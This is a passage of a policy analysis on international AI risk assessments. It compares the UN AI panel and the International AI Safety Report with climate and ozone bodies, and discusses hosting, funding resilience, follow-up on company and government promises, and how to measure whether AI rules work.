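Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but scientists can veto a change that goes against the evidence, as Bommasani describes. Approval makes a summary harder for governments to disown, but it takes time and can lead them to cut content. In 2014, for example, governments removed charts of emissions by country income group from a summary, although the charts stayed in the longer report. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, mention a related accusation that the search for compromise has made the panel too optimistic about the impacts of climate change.

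Governments can also influence who leads an assessment, as well as what it says. In 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House whether Robert Watson, chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, could be replaced. The United States supported another candidate the following year, and Watson lost the election.

IPBES gives governments a similar role but is more flexible. Governments usually examine its summaries in less detail, and authors may use government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as scientific papers. This flexibility has made IPBES somewhat less consistent, according to Pouget and colleagues. A 2019 review suggested that IPBES should do more to feed its work into policy.

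In the UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. The General Assembly then acknowledges each report in a resolution, which gives it some official weight. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards, whereas AI changes quickly and involves a lot of money. The UN Panel ended up closer to UNSCEAR than to the climate panel, since no government approves its reports.

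Conflicts of interest among company experts are a separate problem. The ozone treaty's technology panel includes engineers from firms that make or use the chemicals, because they know which substitutes work. Governments nominate them, and they must disclose their interests. The arrangement has worked fairly well, probably in part because many of those firms could earn money from the substitutes. An AI company whose main product turns out to be dangerous may have nothing else to sell, so its staff on an AI panel would be under more pressure to protect its interests.

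### Proposals that the UN Panel has overtaken

Researchers had proposed several designs for international AI assessments before the UN Panel existed. Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2024, suggested two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, involving governments closely, as the climate panel does, to give them a sense of ownership. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year to keep up with the technology, and it would cover only the risks of the most advanced systems.

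In April 2025, while the UN was still negotiating its panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a plan from Oxford for a single body intended to be both fast and supported by governments. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without ties to industry or government would write the annual report. Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and development goals. Each group would publish a report and then an update six months later. With 15 to 20 people per group, 60 to 80 experts would produce eight documents a year, besides the annual report.

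A council of 40 states would approve the annual report. Changing a sentence would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, but any state could add a footnote recording its disagreement. A powerful government could therefore put its objection on record but could not delete a finding by itself, which it can do when a text needs consensus. A bloc of 27 states could still rewrite a correct finding that it disliked.

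The UN Panel has superseded the main structure of both plans. It reports every year, which is faster than the UN track in the Carnegie plan, and it has no council of states, so the proposed voting rule cannot apply. Governments have less ownership of the Panel than either plan proposed. The half-yearly reports could still work, because the Panel could publish some of its briefs on a fixed schedule.

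### Proposals that are still open

Pouget and colleagues wanted the other Carnegie track, the successor to the first Safety Report, to have a permanent host, long-term funding and a lasting mandate. More than two years later, it has none of these. They compared three possible hosts. The International Science Council, listed in the table, is a nongovernmental organisation that connects scientific bodies around the world.

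| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness in disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Some of these ratings need revision. The Network has since run joint tests, but it still lacks a common budget and secretariat, and its change of name and emphasis makes it look less robust. The OECD has gained experience by running an incident monitor and supplying scenarios for the second Safety Report. It usually decides by consensus among its 38 mostly wealthy members, which do not include China. The Science Council would be easier for China to accept, but it often gets its money project by project, and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment ended because it was funded this way. The OECD is probably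 the best choice for ensuring a third edition, and the Science Council for keeping both the United States and China reading.

The future of the AI summits matters to the Safety Report because they have given it an audience and a deadline. Its first edition came out shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025 and its second shortly before the Delhi summit a year later. However, each host sets the agenda. In 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, called for attention to the full range of AI risks. Bommasani recalls that her successor, J.D. Vance, said at the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety."

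In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues proposed to give the summits a standing structure:

- A small permanent team would work alongside each host's own staff.
- The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a group of three.
- Countries would bid to host, and members would choose the winner two years ahead.
- One track would deal only with advanced AI, for leading AI countries and companies. A second, broader track would be open to more countries.
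- Technical meetings between the annual summits would follow up on earlier promises.

This would give the Safety Report a regular date and a group of ministers who expect it. But it would not bind a host that has lost interest, because hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produces. Henry de Zoete, who co-wrote the paper, wanted to go further and hold a summit every six months, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. That would suit the report's short updates but give hosts much less time to prepare.

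Only part of the plan has come about. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) reports that the series has announced hosts through 2028 but still relies on an improvised secretariat and on agendas set by each host. The UN Panel does not organise summits, so it hasn't made the proposal obsolete, but the UN's meetings on AI now compete with the summits for ministers' time. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers and chairs the report that would benefit, so he has an interest in the outcome, although the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

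The oldest and broadest proposal, *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023), called for one organisation to collect incidents, register the most important AI systems, gather data on spending and use, study effects on areas such as jobs and schools, offer governments model laws, and publish an annual report with predictions. The plan for a single institution is now out of date, because the UN Panel writes an annual report and the OECD collects incidents. Offering model laws would also break the rule against giving advice.

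No international body seems to have built a register of how many people each AI system affects, for how many hours and with how much at stake. Such a register may be the most useful part left to build. With it, analysts could compare incident counts with actual use, if companies supplied the figures.

Bommasani's 2025 proposal needs the least new institutional structure. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to help researchers find out what they agree on. A standing group would work year-round, a special track would invite suitable papers, and the conference would hold debates with surveys before and after. He gives two example questions: which tests regulators should trust, and what threshold, such as the computing power used in training, should determine which models a law covers.

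He wrote before the UN Panel existed, and the Panel now does some of this work. But it has 40 members, while more than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024. A yearly survey of attendees with fixed questions could show whether researchers' views are changing or only the views of whoever sits on a panel. The survey would not need a new mandate, because NeurIPS already meets every December. However, AI researchers are not experts on labour markets or farming, and the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies.

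### Four shocks

The table shows how five designs would probably cope with four kinds of trouble. The last row covers Carnegie's idea of a permanent host, with the OECD as the example.

| | Largest funder leaves | Host loses interest | Leading AI state withdraws | A finding angers a powerful government or company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run, like the climate panel | Cuts, then slow decline | Small risk | Continues with less money | One government can hold up budgets and timetables |
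| Required by a treaty, like the ozone panels | Fewer staff, but the duty remains | Small risk | Serious if the state leaves the treaty too | Governments can ignore the advice but not easily cancel the next report |
| UN Panel | Unclear, as its donors are not public | Small risk | Continues, perhaps with less access to models | Greatest danger when members need reappointment |
| Safety Report with one host | Probably stops | The same event as losing the funder | Continues, perhaps with less access | Depends on how firmly the host protects it |
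| Safety Report at the OECD | Continues if other members pay | Moderate risk | Continues if the rest still agree | A member could block the next mandate |

The climate panel has already been through the first shock. Its reserve at the start of 2026 would have covered about 19 months of planned spending with no income, which gives other countries time to step in. Europe and China could take on bigger roles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026). The Safety Report has no publicly disclosed reserve. A fund held outside the UK government and large enough for one edition would give its team a year to look for another host.

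A withdrawal by the United States or China would hurt an AI assessment more than a climate assessment. Scientists in other countries can measure carbon dioxide without American permission, and American universities have organised their own nominations of climate authors since their government stopped making them. But most of the strongest AI models belong to a few American companies. If the US government told those companies not to cooperate, American professors could still write chapters, but they would know little more about unreleased models than anyone else. No institutional design fully solves this, but agreements made directly with companies in several countries help prevent a single government from cutting off all access.

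An angry government can do less once a report is out, but it can still threaten the next round of funding and appointments. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from formally welcoming a climate panel report on 1.5°C of warming that earlier negotiators had asked for, but people read it anyway. An international assessment of farming, which Watson directed after he lost his post at the climate panel, fared worse. The biotechnology companies Monsanto and Syngenta pulled out shortly before its completion in 2008, unhappy with how drafts treated genetically modified crops, and the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully endorse the result. The assessment cost around $10 million and had no second edition. The quarrel was probably not the only reason, since the assessment also had no mandate to continue.

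### One central body or several

A single body could use the same definitions throughout, ask each company for data once, and draw on the best experts without competing for them. Ministers could not pick whichever report was more convenient. Bommasani also argues that parallel attempts to build expert consensus can divide a field, whereas duplicate research usually does no harm. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that no other institution combines the UN Panel's scope, representation and standing.

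Pouget and colleagues reply that one body cannot meet all the demands governments make. Including every country slows the work, covering every topic leaves less room for the hardest ones, and relying only on peer-reviewed papers excludes much of the newest evidence. They cite the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change as an outside report that strengthened the central process. The British government commissioned it, and the UN drew on it without any formal agreement to do so.

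Several bodies also protect the series against the end of one of them. Suppose an assessment has a 20% chance of ending within five years. With one body, that is the chance of being left with nothing. With two independent bodies, it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But now suppose there is a 10% chance of some event that would end both, such as the loss of a shared leader or supporter, and that each body's total risk is still 20%. Each then has about an 11% chance of ending for reasons of its own if the shared event does not happen:

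0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.11, or 11%

Having both the Safety Report and the UN Panel helps, but probably less than it seems to, because they have Bengio in common and draw on overlapping research.

The case for two reports is stronger for AI than it was for climate change, because a broad UN report and a fast technical one need different procedures. They should have separate funding and, before long, separate leaders. They could still share definitions, a few standing questions and an archive, so that if one report ended, the other could continue its most important measurements.

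## Checking what was done with the findings

The UN Panel describes translation software that turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. The language was Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. For the finding to make a hospital there safer, four things would have to happen:

1. Someone puts the finding to the government, for example at a UN meeting.
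2. The health ministry commits to a specific action by a certain date, such as allowing hospitals to use only software that has passed a medical translation test in Tigrinya.
3. Someone records whether the ministry did it.
4. The next edition's authors look for an effect, for example by checking whether dangerous translation errors have become rarer.

The third and fourth steps can produce different results. If 90 of 100 hospitals switch to tested software on time, the ministry has kept its promise, but errors may stay as common as before because the test was too easy. Errors may also fall because a company improved its software, even if the ministry did nothing.

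Research gaps are the easiest thing to follow up, because doing so does not require checking on any government. The UN Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and its use of energy and water. The Panel's next report could mark each gap as closed, narrower or unchanged.

### Who collects the data

Following up on national policies requires data from each country. Fournier-Tombs describes four ways in which the UN and its member states have divided this work in other fields:

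| Who collects | Who analyses | Example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | Climate panel | One central effort | Can miss local conditions |
| UN | UN, country by country | Food insecurity classification | Heavy for the UN | Needs close coordination with many national agencies |
| Each country | The country first, then the UN | Self-reports on epidemics to the World Health Organization (WHO) and on aviation safety to the UN's aviation agency | Mostly falls on countries | Reports vary in quality and may be late or incomplete |
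| UN | Each country | Open data hubs, such as the World Bank's on climate | Moderate | Helps little where nobody can analyse the data |

Her article does not give the cost and weakness listed in the last row, but they follow from the design. A ministry without a statistician can make little use of a hub's figures on AI fraud.

Fournier-Tombs expected the UN Panel to start with a global assessment, and it did. She suggests that an observatory, such as the OECD's or UNESCO's, could later assess individual countries for the Panel. If two people needed a month per country, assessing 193 countries would take 386 months of work, or about 32 full-time staff for a year. Self-reports would cost the UN much less, but governments have a reason to make themselves look good, so WHO and the aviation agency also send outside experts to check countries. An AI observatory could collect short self-reports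 from every country and check 20 countries a year, which at the same rate would take three to four full-time staff.

### When a measurement triggers action

The food insecurity classification grades areas from 1 (little or no food insecurity) to 5 (famine). For famine, at least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished, and hunger and related disease must kill at least two in every 10,000 people a day. Fournier-Tombs writes that crossing level 2 can trigger intervention. Aid agencies usually count people at level 3 and above as needing urgent help, which fits her description if crossing level 2 means exceeding it.

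Donors still decide whether to pay, so the trigger is not automatic. The trigger also has to come well before the disaster. By a common estimate, about half of the roughly 260,000 people who died in Somalia's 2011 famine were already dead when the UN declared it.

A good trigger for AI would need a measure that is close to the harm, works the same way everywhere and is precise enough to show whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's time horizon is too imprecise at the top of its scale. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a government with a trigger at 20 hours could not have told whether the model had crossed it.

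A government can allow for error by setting the trigger lower. If it thinks the danger starts at a time horizon of 40 hours, and that readings may be too low by a factor of 2.3, it should act when the reading reaches 40 ÷ 2.3, or about 17 hours. If the readings are accurate and the time horizon doubles every four months, it will have acted about five months early. Acting that early does little harm if the response is extra monitoring, but a lot if it is a ban.

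The UN Panel notes that leading AI developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the companies set themselves. But the same company also runs the test and loses money if the model fails. In the food classification, by contrast, analysts from governments, UN agencies and charities have to agree on a grade.

Fraud is probably the AI risk closest to having a usable trigger, because surveys can measure it without help from AI companies. If 100 of 10,000 adults in a survey have lost money to a caller with a cloned voice, the 95% interval runs from about 80 to 120, so a government could tell that the rate was below a trigger of 200 per 10,000. Some victims never learn that the voice was artificial, so the survey would have to describe the trick rather than ask about AI.

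No comparable measure exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Governments could still use rough capability scores to trigger cheap, reversible steps, such as an outside test.

### What the UN Global Dialogue decided

The UN Panel presents its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in the same resolution as the Panel. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, had more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries.

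The main outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
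- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

The summary's four points don't specify who must act or by when, so nobody can check next year whether governments have acted on them. Each government could have made a modest promise that anyone could check, such as reporting by March 2027 how many of its staff can test an AI system.

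Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the session, while most other groups ranked safety first. The consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions. They also describe US participation in the session as working-level, with remarks by a White House adviser.

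Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, object that the UN has no authority to turn these talks into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to separate well-documented harms from questions that need more discussion, and to set clearer expectations for how companies and governments should handle those harms. That would make follow-up much easier even without enforcement, because people need only a clear promise to keep a public record of who did what.

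A more immediate problem is that the Dialogue may end after 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* announces a session for 3–4 May 2027, which will be the first that can look back at an earlier report. But the founding resolution, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), schedules sessions only for 2026 and 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends the mandate, there will be no session in 2028 where anyone can ask what came of the 2027 report.

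### The Hiroshima reports

Companies' promises have been more specific than governments'. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary list of 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as finding and reducing risks and labelling AI-made content. The G7 later asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies follow the code. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to describe their practices in a report that the OECD publishes in full.

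*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States and none from China. The reports ran from nine to 60 pages, although every organisation had the same 39 questions. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it. A reader could learn a lot about one company from its report but could hardly tell which of two companies was more careful.

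The OECD revised the form in May 2026. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025. For example, OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

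These figures are useful, but they are self-reported and can't show a trend yet. Suppose 20 of 25 organisations reported a practice in 2025 and 20 of 31 did in 2026. The share would fall from 80% to 65% even if no organisation had dropped the practice, because the six newcomers did not have it. The OECD could avoid this by also publishing results for the organisations that reported both times.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form, and the OECD (2026) named 55 of them in May. The list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. Even if all 31 reports came from listed organisations, only 56% of those organisations had reported by the end of September. The OECD will use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis, so others may still report.

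### Counting promises kept

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks from their most capable models by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, which keeps a list of these frameworks, counted 12 companies that had published one, all of them among the 20 signatories.

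The count does not show whether companies follow their frameworks, including their promises about testing models and holding back dangerous ones. A company can publish a careful document and ignore it, or test its models thoroughly without publishing anything.

Z.AI and MiniMax, two Chinese signatories, were not on METR's list, but they are among nine Chinese developers whose releases the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 of 857 releases since 2021 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately. The 3.6% figure covers almost six years, so it doesn't show any improvement over that time. Yearly figures that separate major models from minor versions would be more informative.

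Companies can also stop doing what they once agreed to. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, leading companies supported a role for governments in testing models before release. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic withheld a model from the UK's institute in September 2026. A tracker that had marked the promise as kept in 2024 would by then have been wrong, so each entry needs a date and a regular check.

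The newest promises are unusually easy to check. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. After the December deadline, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. It will take much longer to learn whether the auditors find problems and whether the companies fix them.

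The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose founders include several large technology companies. After the Delhi summit of February 2026, it committed in *Building Momentum* to determining what participants had agreed at each summit and how much of it they had done. No results seem to be public yet. Some of its partners made the promises it would be checking, so it should publish the evidence behind each verdict.

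### Britain's Manchester Compact

The next set of promises may come from the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on advanced AI. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

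Incident reporting and safety checks are fairly easy to follow up. An observatory can see whether a government has a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, and can count how many major models had an outside check before release. Human control is the centre of the proposal and the hardest part to check. The UN Panel finds that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. A company could claim to have human oversight because an employee clicks "approve" on 2,000 agent actions a day. The Compact could instead call for a testable measure, such as the time staff need to stop an agent during an unannounced drill.

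Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This could produce common rules, but slow talks could delay the British law. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to an agreement.

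### Whether a rule changed the risk

Even if every government and company keeps its promises, the promised actions may not work. The UN Panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics and technical standards, and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some have no measuring tools, and others measure only inputs. For example, the number of inspectors a ministry trains is an input, while the number of unsafe systems those inspectors take off the market is closer to an effect. Tanner and colleagues report that the Panel plans a brief on how effective these instruments are.

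Countries that adopt the same rule at different times can provide the comparison that a simple before-and-after count lacks. Suppose three countries require phone companies to block calls with faked numbers, and yearly surveys count the victims of voice-cloning fraud per 10,000 adults:

| Country | Rule starts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2027 | 100 | 110 | 150 | 190 |
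| B | January 2028 | 60 | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| C | January 2029 | 150 | 190 | 230 | 240 |

The rule seems to slow the rise in fraud, although each government's critics could call it a failure because fraud still rises in all three countries. In 2027 fraud rises by 10 cases per 10,000 adults in country A and by 40 in B and C, which suggests that the rule prevented about 30 in A. In 2028 country B adopts the rule, and fraud rises by 10 there, compared with 40 in C. One lucky event, such as the arrest of a large gang, could explain the first difference but is unlikely to explain both. The comparison ends in 2029, when all three countries have the rule.

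Analysts should compare a country only with others that have not yet adopted the rule. Suppose the rule worked better in its second year, so that country A's figure rose by only 20 in 2028. Comparing B's rise of 10 with A's rise of 20 would make the rule seem to prevent 10 cases instead of 30.

Scammers can also distort the comparison by moving between countries. If 10 of country B's 40 extra cases in 2027 came from gangs the rule drove out of A, the rule prevented only 20 cases per 10,000 adults in A and moved some of the harm to B. Countries may also adopt a rule just after an unusually bad year, when fraud would have fallen anyway.

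Small surveys could miss the effect. With 10,000 adults per country each year, the comparison of A with B in 2027 has a margin of error of about 38 cases, which is larger than the effect of 30. With 40,000 adults, the margin falls to about 19. Several governments would have to agree on the survey and pay for it before the first rule takes effect.

This method suits rules for phone companies, banks or hospitals better than rules for AI developers. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a safeguard that one country requires may also protect people in countries that don't require it. Those countries then no longer show what would have happened without the rule.

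The European Union's AI Act illustrates another limit. Its transparency rules took effect in August 2026, while the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues. The gap helps analysts separate the effects of the two sets of rules, although companies may prepare for the later duties in advance. But because each set starts at the same time throughout the EU, analysts have to compare the EU with countries outside it, which differ in many other ways.

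### Does follow-up turn science into politics?

Tanner and colleagues report that the UN Panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the Panel's evidence. Checking whether governments kept their promises could politicise it too. If scientists write that a country broke its promise, its government may attack their findings or block their reappointment. The food insecurity classification has had this problem. Sudan's government suspended its participation in December 2024, just before a report found that famine was spreading there.

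One reply is that recording facts can be separated from judging them. An assessment could record that a company promised a framework by February 2025 and published one in June, and leave others to judge whether the framework is too weak. The OECD largely works this way with the Hiroshima reports, publishing them in full with a disclaimer that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

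Climate policy divides the work among several bodies. The climate panel assesses the science, the UN Environment Programme's yearly Emissions Gap Report compares countries' pledges with the emissions cuts needed, and independent groups grade individual governments. Because the panel does not issue the grades, a government that resents its grade has little reason to attack the panel.

The separation is never complete, because someone has to decide which promises to list and whether a three-page framework counts as one. A recorder can limit bias by publishing its criteria in advance and letting governments and companies reply next to their entries. The UN Panel should probably not be the recorder for AI, because its members need the General Assembly to reappoint them. The OECD has the most experience with company reports, but it answers to its member governments, so a university group would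 be better for checking those governments' promises.
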